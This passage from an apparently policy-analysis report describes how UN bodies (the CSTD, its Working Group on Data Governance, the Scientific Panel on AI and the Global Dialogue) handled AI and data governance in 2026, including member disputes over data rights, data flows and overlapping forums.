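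| UNGIS | An updated joint road map, and news on widening its membership | Shared targets for the agencies' work on AI |
| A task force on finance, led by ITU | An assessment of gaps in funding for digital development, with recommendations | Money for computing power and training |
| The Partnership on Measuring Information and Communications Technology for Development | A review of digital indicators, with possible new ones that go beyond access | Measures of who develops AI as well as who uses it |

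A government that wants paragraph 24 to lead to action should probably approach the agencies before they finish their road maps. It could ask for a specific target, such as a number of people to train or an amount of computing time for universities in poorer countries.

### AI in the STI resolution

AI appears almost entirely in the preamble of the STI text, the part that gives reasons but contains no calls for action. Because AI was the priority theme, this text was the obvious place for the fourteen recommendations in the Secretary-General's report. The preamble mentions AI's growing impact on environmental sustainability, the need for its responsible use, and the importance of developing and deploying it ethically, safely and inclusively. The operative part, which contains the resolution's recommendations, mentions AI only once, when thanking the Gender Advisory Board for its contribution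 to the AI panel.

This is still more than in 2025, when AI appeared in the STI text only in the title of an UNCTAD report.

Some of the secretariat's advice has a counterpart in the operative part. The members encourage governments to support open science, teach science and digital skills, and protect data. In 2026 they added a phrase about "ethical and responsible use of emerging technologies". But most of this wording was already in the 2025 text, which predates the secretariat's AI report. Regulatory sandboxes, intellectual property rules and AI research centres are missing.

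The members encourage governments to take "the findings of the Commission" into account, and a ministry could argue that this covers AI. That argument is weak because the report is the Secretary-General's, and the members never endorsed its recommendations but only welcomed the Commission's "work" on the theme.

A priority theme can appear in a resolution's operative part as well as its preamble. Technology foresight was a theme in 2025, and it appears in at least a dozen recommendations in that year's STI text, though some of the wording may be older. The approach governments took to the 2026 text probably left little room for a new subject. In 2025 they had recommended informal talks to make the resolution more efficient, on the basis of the existing text and "retaining the equilibrium reached in previous years". They then cut the list of recommendations from 59 to 42. A delegation that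 wants AI in the operative part would probably do better to add a few words to an existing recommendation than to propose a new one.

### Adoption and the two-year cycle

ECOSOC adopted both texts on 21 July 2026 without a vote, the STI text as resolution 2026/14. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, nobody asked to speak when the presiding officer invited comments after a recorded briefing by Zhang. No government objected to either resolution, including those that had raised objections in Geneva. The transcript contains the words "I now call the vote", but this looks like a speech-recognition error, since no vote followed.

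The Commission has historically negotiated the WSIS resolution every year, as USCIB notes. The move to a two-year cycle from 2028 should save time, especially for small delegations.

The road maps and the finance recommendations, however, will arrive in April 2027, when no WSIS negotiation is due. Governments can comment on them then, but will have no regular WSIS text in which to respond until 2028. The STI resolution is the best opportunity for new wording on AI in 2027, and the members plan to continue informal consultations on it before the session.

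## Connecting the Commission to UN work on data and AI governance

Only governments negotiate the Commission's resolutions, but half the seats in its Working Group on Data Governance belong to people from companies, NGOs, universities and technical bodies. The group is drafting recommendations on how governments and companies should handle data, including the data that developers use to train AI models. The draft goes to the Commission in April 2027 and then to the General Assembly.

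The Assembly asked for the group in paragraph 48 of the Global Digital Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*. It wanted a dialogue among governments and other stakeholders on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development", and suggested four subjects for recommendations:

- basic principles of data governance
- interoperability, meaning ways to make national, regional and international data systems work together
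- sharing the benefits of data
- safe and trusted data flows, including across borders

The Assembly only encouraged the group to report by its 81st session and said the recommendations "may include" these subjects, so the group can leave one out without breaching its mandate.

### Members and working methods

The Commission's bureau settled on 27 state and 27 non-state members for the working group on data governance in March 2025, after consultations. Africa has seven of the state seats, Asia and the Pacific six, the Western group six, Latin America and the Caribbean five, and Eastern Europe three. China, India, Brazil and the United States are all members. Non-state members joined through calls for applications, with eligibility criteria for each type of applicant, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. Business and civil society have eight seats each, academia seven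 and technical bodies four.

The list in UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* includes Microsoft, Alibaba and the International Chamber of Commerce, as well as NGOs such as IT for Change and the Open Knowledge Foundation. Thirty international organisations are observers.

Péter Major of Hungary chaired the group until his death in 2025. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization, took over, at first as interim chair. Kah is the vice-chair for states. The non-state members elected Claire Melamed of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data as their vice-chair.

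At the first meeting, in May 2025, members argued mainly about the terms of reference. According to CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the United States said that data governance was a matter for each state, and that the group should share information and build capacity rather than write universal principles. It also refused to reaffirm the SDGs. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria wanted to keep the Compact's language on the SDGs and equity. In July the members agreed to refer to paragraph 48 without repeating its text. This settled the dispute over wording, but a government can still interpret the paragraph as narrowly as it likes.

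Members also disagreed about how the report should handle differing views. Austria and Switzerland wanted it to record them, while the United States insisted that even a summary of dissent needed consensus. Under the final rules, members first try to agree on a description of their differences. If they fail, the chair writes a balanced note that does not label any view as the majority's. Members may comment on the note but apparently cannot block it. These notes could be the most informative part of the report.

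One government and one non-state member lead the work on each subject:

| Track | Government | Non-state member |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Tanzania | Alejandro Saucedo, of the online retailer Zalando |
| Interoperability | Indonesia | Renata Ávila, Open Knowledge Foundation |
| Sharing benefits | Brazil | Nick Ashton-Hart, of the consultancy APCO |
| Data flows | Ecuador | Wendy Hall, University of Southampton |

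Organisations without a seat may attend the meetings as observers, in person or online, and contribute to the discussion. In 2025 the secretariat sent observers the same drafts as it sent to members. Access is much easier than at the Commission itself.

### How data rules affect AI

The group's mandate does not mention AI, but data rules affect AI systems, starting with a developer's choice of training data. In the zero draft, the first full draft of its report, the group wrote that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". The quotation comes from a brief for the group by Melamed's organisation, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The brief explains what this could mean in practice.

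Provenance is the record of where data came from, what licence covers it, and what anyone has done to it since. With this record, an auditor can work out whether a model fails because of bad data or bad design. A community can check whether a developer used its data, and a developer can find and remove poor AI-generated text before training on it.

Bias often starts with gaps in the data. A model trained on little data in a language will perform worse for its speakers. The Partnership wants governments and developers to fill these gaps instead of trying to correct the finished model. This work can be slow. According to the UN's digital technology office, ODET (2026), the builders of an emergency reporting service in Malawi had to collect thousands of voice recordings, starting from almost nothing. People can now call a toll-free number from a basic phone, and software trained on those recordings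 transcribes their reports.

The Partnership describes copyright rules that differ between countries and exceptions that are decided case by case. It suggests clearer licences and payment schemes that reach individual creators as well as large rights holders. It also wants governments to recognise that the people who label training data, often on short contracts and low pay, should share in the benefits.

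A company can delete the questions that users type into a finished model, but it may be unable to remove personal information that the model learned in training. The Partnership therefore recommends separate cross-border rules for training data and user questions. It also warns that developers may move training to countries with weak privacy protection, which no government can prevent alone.

Better records would not solve the problem of sharing benefits. ODET points out that once a developer has combined and transformed many datasets, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to the product. A provenance record might show that a village's recordings went into a model, but not what share of the income the village should get.

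One option is to charge for access, which avoids the calculation. ODET describes a South African speech dataset that is free for African researchers, while other users pay a fee that funds more local data. Charging only works while somebody controls access, so it would do little for data that is already public. India's data protection law of 2023, for example, does not cover publicly available personal data.

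### Where the members disagree

Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, a member of the group, sorted the submissions received by December 2025 into opposing camps. The paper (Gurumurthy 2026, in *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*) argues for one side throughout, so Canada or the ICC might well describe their positions differently.

**Individual or collective rights.** By this account, Canada, Finland and the ICC treat privacy and personal data protection as enough to safeguard people's rights. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, and the ETC Group, an NGO that monitors new technologies, also want communities to have rights over their combined data. An AI developer could remove every name from a set of health records and satisfy most privacy rules, yet the community that supplied the records would still have no say in their use and no share of the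 proceeds.

UNESCO and Switzerland see interoperability as a way to create public value or give citizens more control over their data. Derechos Digitales and Linnet Taylor, an academic member from Tilburg University, warn that connecting systems without deciding who may use the data, and for what, will mainly help companies that are already dominant. These positions seem reconcilable, since Gurumurthy proposes tiered access and agreements that limit the purposes of sharing, and cites UNESCO in support.

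The ICC, Canada and the Japanese company NTT Data argue that countries need open data flows to join global innovation markets, and that rules requiring companies to store data locally would shut countries out. Indonesia and Iran reply that open flows do not bring development by themselves, because countries differ greatly in infrastructure, capital and bargaining power. Gurumurthy calls a state's right to regulate these flows "non-negotiable".

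The same shortage of computing capacity limits both positions. ODET notes that Africa has well under one per cent of the world's data centre capacity. A government there may therefore win the right to keep data at home but have nowhere to process it. Sending the data abroad brings no return either unless someone has negotiated terms. An agreement on computing power and licence terms would probably help such a government more than winning on the principle.

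### From the zero draft to the General Assembly

The work has taken longer than planned. The secretariat's proposed timetable of March 2025 (CSTD, 2025) allowed for at most five meetings and a report to the Commission in April 2026. Patriota instead gave the Commission an update that April, and the members considered the zero draft on 18–19 June, at a meeting announced in UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. They had two more meetings scheduled, for September and for 4–5 November 2026, and UNCTAD described the second as another step in preparing the report. The delay does not breach the mandate, since the Assembly's 81st session runs until September 2027.

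The Commission's intersessional panel was set for 6 November, the day after the working group's eighth meeting. Its subject was the priority theme for 2027, "Data Governance for Development: From Asymmetry to Equitable Stewardship". In May 2025, Gurumurthy and the Gambia had asked for the working group's terms of reference to mention explicitly stewardship and remedies for "power asymmetries". The Commission's theme now includes both ideas, but not "sovereignty", which they had also wanted.

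The secretariat asked contributors seven questions, on matters such as inequality, national laws and international partnerships. The United Kingdom and Iran were among those that replied. ODET's answers contain the most specific proposals for the Commission:

- explore data fiduciaries, neutral intermediaries that manage access to data and see that providers get a fair return
- reward those who share data, for instance with training or better public services
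- finance datasets in neglected languages as long-term public goods
- recognise the consent of a community where its members hold knowledge in common

Zhang (2026), in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, told ECOSOC that the members will consider the group's report at the session of 19–23 April 2027, before it goes to the Assembly. Paragraph 48 gives the Commission no explicit power to rewrite the report, but the members could comment on it in the STI resolution they will be negotiating that week.

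The United States and Canada will have lost their Commission seats by then, but they can still defend their positions in the working group and the Assembly. The Assembly does not have to adopt the recommendations. In the Compact, governments promised only to build on the results as they pursue "common understandings" on data governance.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two further bodies specifically for AI in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked them for an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the meeting where governments and others discuss that evidence. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*,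 is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and help AI contribute to the SDGs.

The experts wrote their preliminary report in three months and presented it in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the Dialogue's opening day. They warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). This warning about risk is blunter than anything in the report the Commission debated in April.

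One of the experts, Song Haitao, head of an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and set standards. Song added that the spread of AI agents had widened the gap (Wang Lu and Chen Junxia, Xinhua, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Song's argument gives the Commission a reason to take up the testing of AI models without leaving its development mandate, since capacity-building is already its main subject.

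Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the two-day Dialogue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. The South Centre asked for funding for existing commitments and measurable progress on them.

Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. On either count, far more governments took part than have seats on the Commission.

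Before the meeting, López had spoken of "tangible outcomes", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The written result was a summary by the two co-chairs, who reported four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that countries need the capacity to use and govern AI as well as access to it. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates at the Commission had made similar points in April.

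### Contact between the bodies

The main direct contact was on the afternoon of 20 April 2026, when López and Tammsaar briefed member states at the Commission's session and consulted them about the coming Dialogue. The meeting gave governments a chance to raise the development side of AI before July but created no lasting link. The bodies also send their results to different places.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it produces | Where the result goes |
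|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 43 elected governments | Draft resolutions | ECOSOC |
| Working Group on Data Governance | 27 states and 27 non-state members | A progress report with recommendations | The Commission, then the General Assembly |
| Scientific Panel | 40 independent experts | An annual assessment | The Global Dialogue |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all governments and to stakeholders | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | Governments and the public |

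People and documents partly make up for this. Estonia supplied a co-chair of the Dialogue, has a seat in the working group and helped lead the Commission's STI negotiations in 2026, so it was well placed to carry ideas between them. ODET listed the Panel's preliminary report among the UN documents it drew on for its submission on the 2027 theme.

The timing should also help, because the second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, only weeks after the Commission's session. A government that wants the Dialogue to discuss data rules could bring the working group's report.

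### The dispute over overlapping forums

With so many bodies involved, almost every government says it wants to avoid duplication, but governments draw different conclusions from that goal. The clearest exchange came on 21 April 2026, when the Commission discussed UNGIS's joint road map for the World Summit and Compact commitments. An automatic transcript of the discussion is in CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026).

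Italy, speaking for the European Union, wanted to fit the Compact into existing structures and avoid "the proliferation of new entities". It asked for regular reports to the Commission and for governments to keep reviewing the work there. Switzerland and the United Kingdom proposed using the Commission's discussions between sessions to turn the road map into a practical plan. These governments see a stronger Commission as the solution to duplication. The Commission already reviews the work every year and, unlike the Panel or the Dialogue, can send ECOSOC a draft resolution.

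Some in civil society want more than coordination. Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa proposed that the working group's report list what states must do on data governance, including their budgets and yearly progress reports. The UN could then check governments against that list, whereas the Commission's own resolutions contain mostly encouragement.

Portugal objected that the draft road map gave parts of the World Summit process a more central role than governments had agreed in December 2025, but it did not say which parts. ODET wanted to look beyond that process to other meetings, such as the UN's science and technology forum in New York. It also asked UNGIS to add the 2027 Dialogue to the road map, which listed only the one in Geneva.

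The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, feared that coordination would remain "confined to boardrooms in Geneva and New York". It recommended working through national and regional internet governance forums, which it considered the most affordable option. In the working group, Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft warned against duplicating existing work on data governance and asked the secretariat to compile that work before drafting anything new.

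The complaint about duplication is most convincing when applied to the UN's internal coordination. UNGIS and a separate Working Group on Digital Technologies both track how UN agencies carry out digital commitments. ITU provides the permanent secretariat of UNGIS and co-chairs the Working Group with ODET, and both groups have produced maps of the work for the Commission. Austria and Switzerland asked for closer cooperation between the two groups, and producing a single map seems unlikely to disadvantage anyone.

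The complaint is weaker against the Panel, the Dialogue and the Commission, because the first produces an expert assessment, the second holds an open debate and the third negotiates a text. But their subjects overlap, and each meeting takes a small delegation's time and money. In July 2026 the Dialogue, ITU's AI for Good summit and the annual WSIS Forum took place in Geneva within six days. Holding them together saves on travel, but a ministry that sends one person still has to choose between sessions held at the same time.

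Governments will have another chance to sort out these roles when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the most important decision may be a procedural one about the review's scope, and that it could be made before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. Schoemaker, who works at a UN University research centre, is concerned about countries that have little part in building digital technology. Technical standards reflect the assumptions of those who write them, and everyone else pays to adapt. A government that wants the Commission to have a larger role in AI would therefore do better to raise it before the scope is settled than to wait for the April session.
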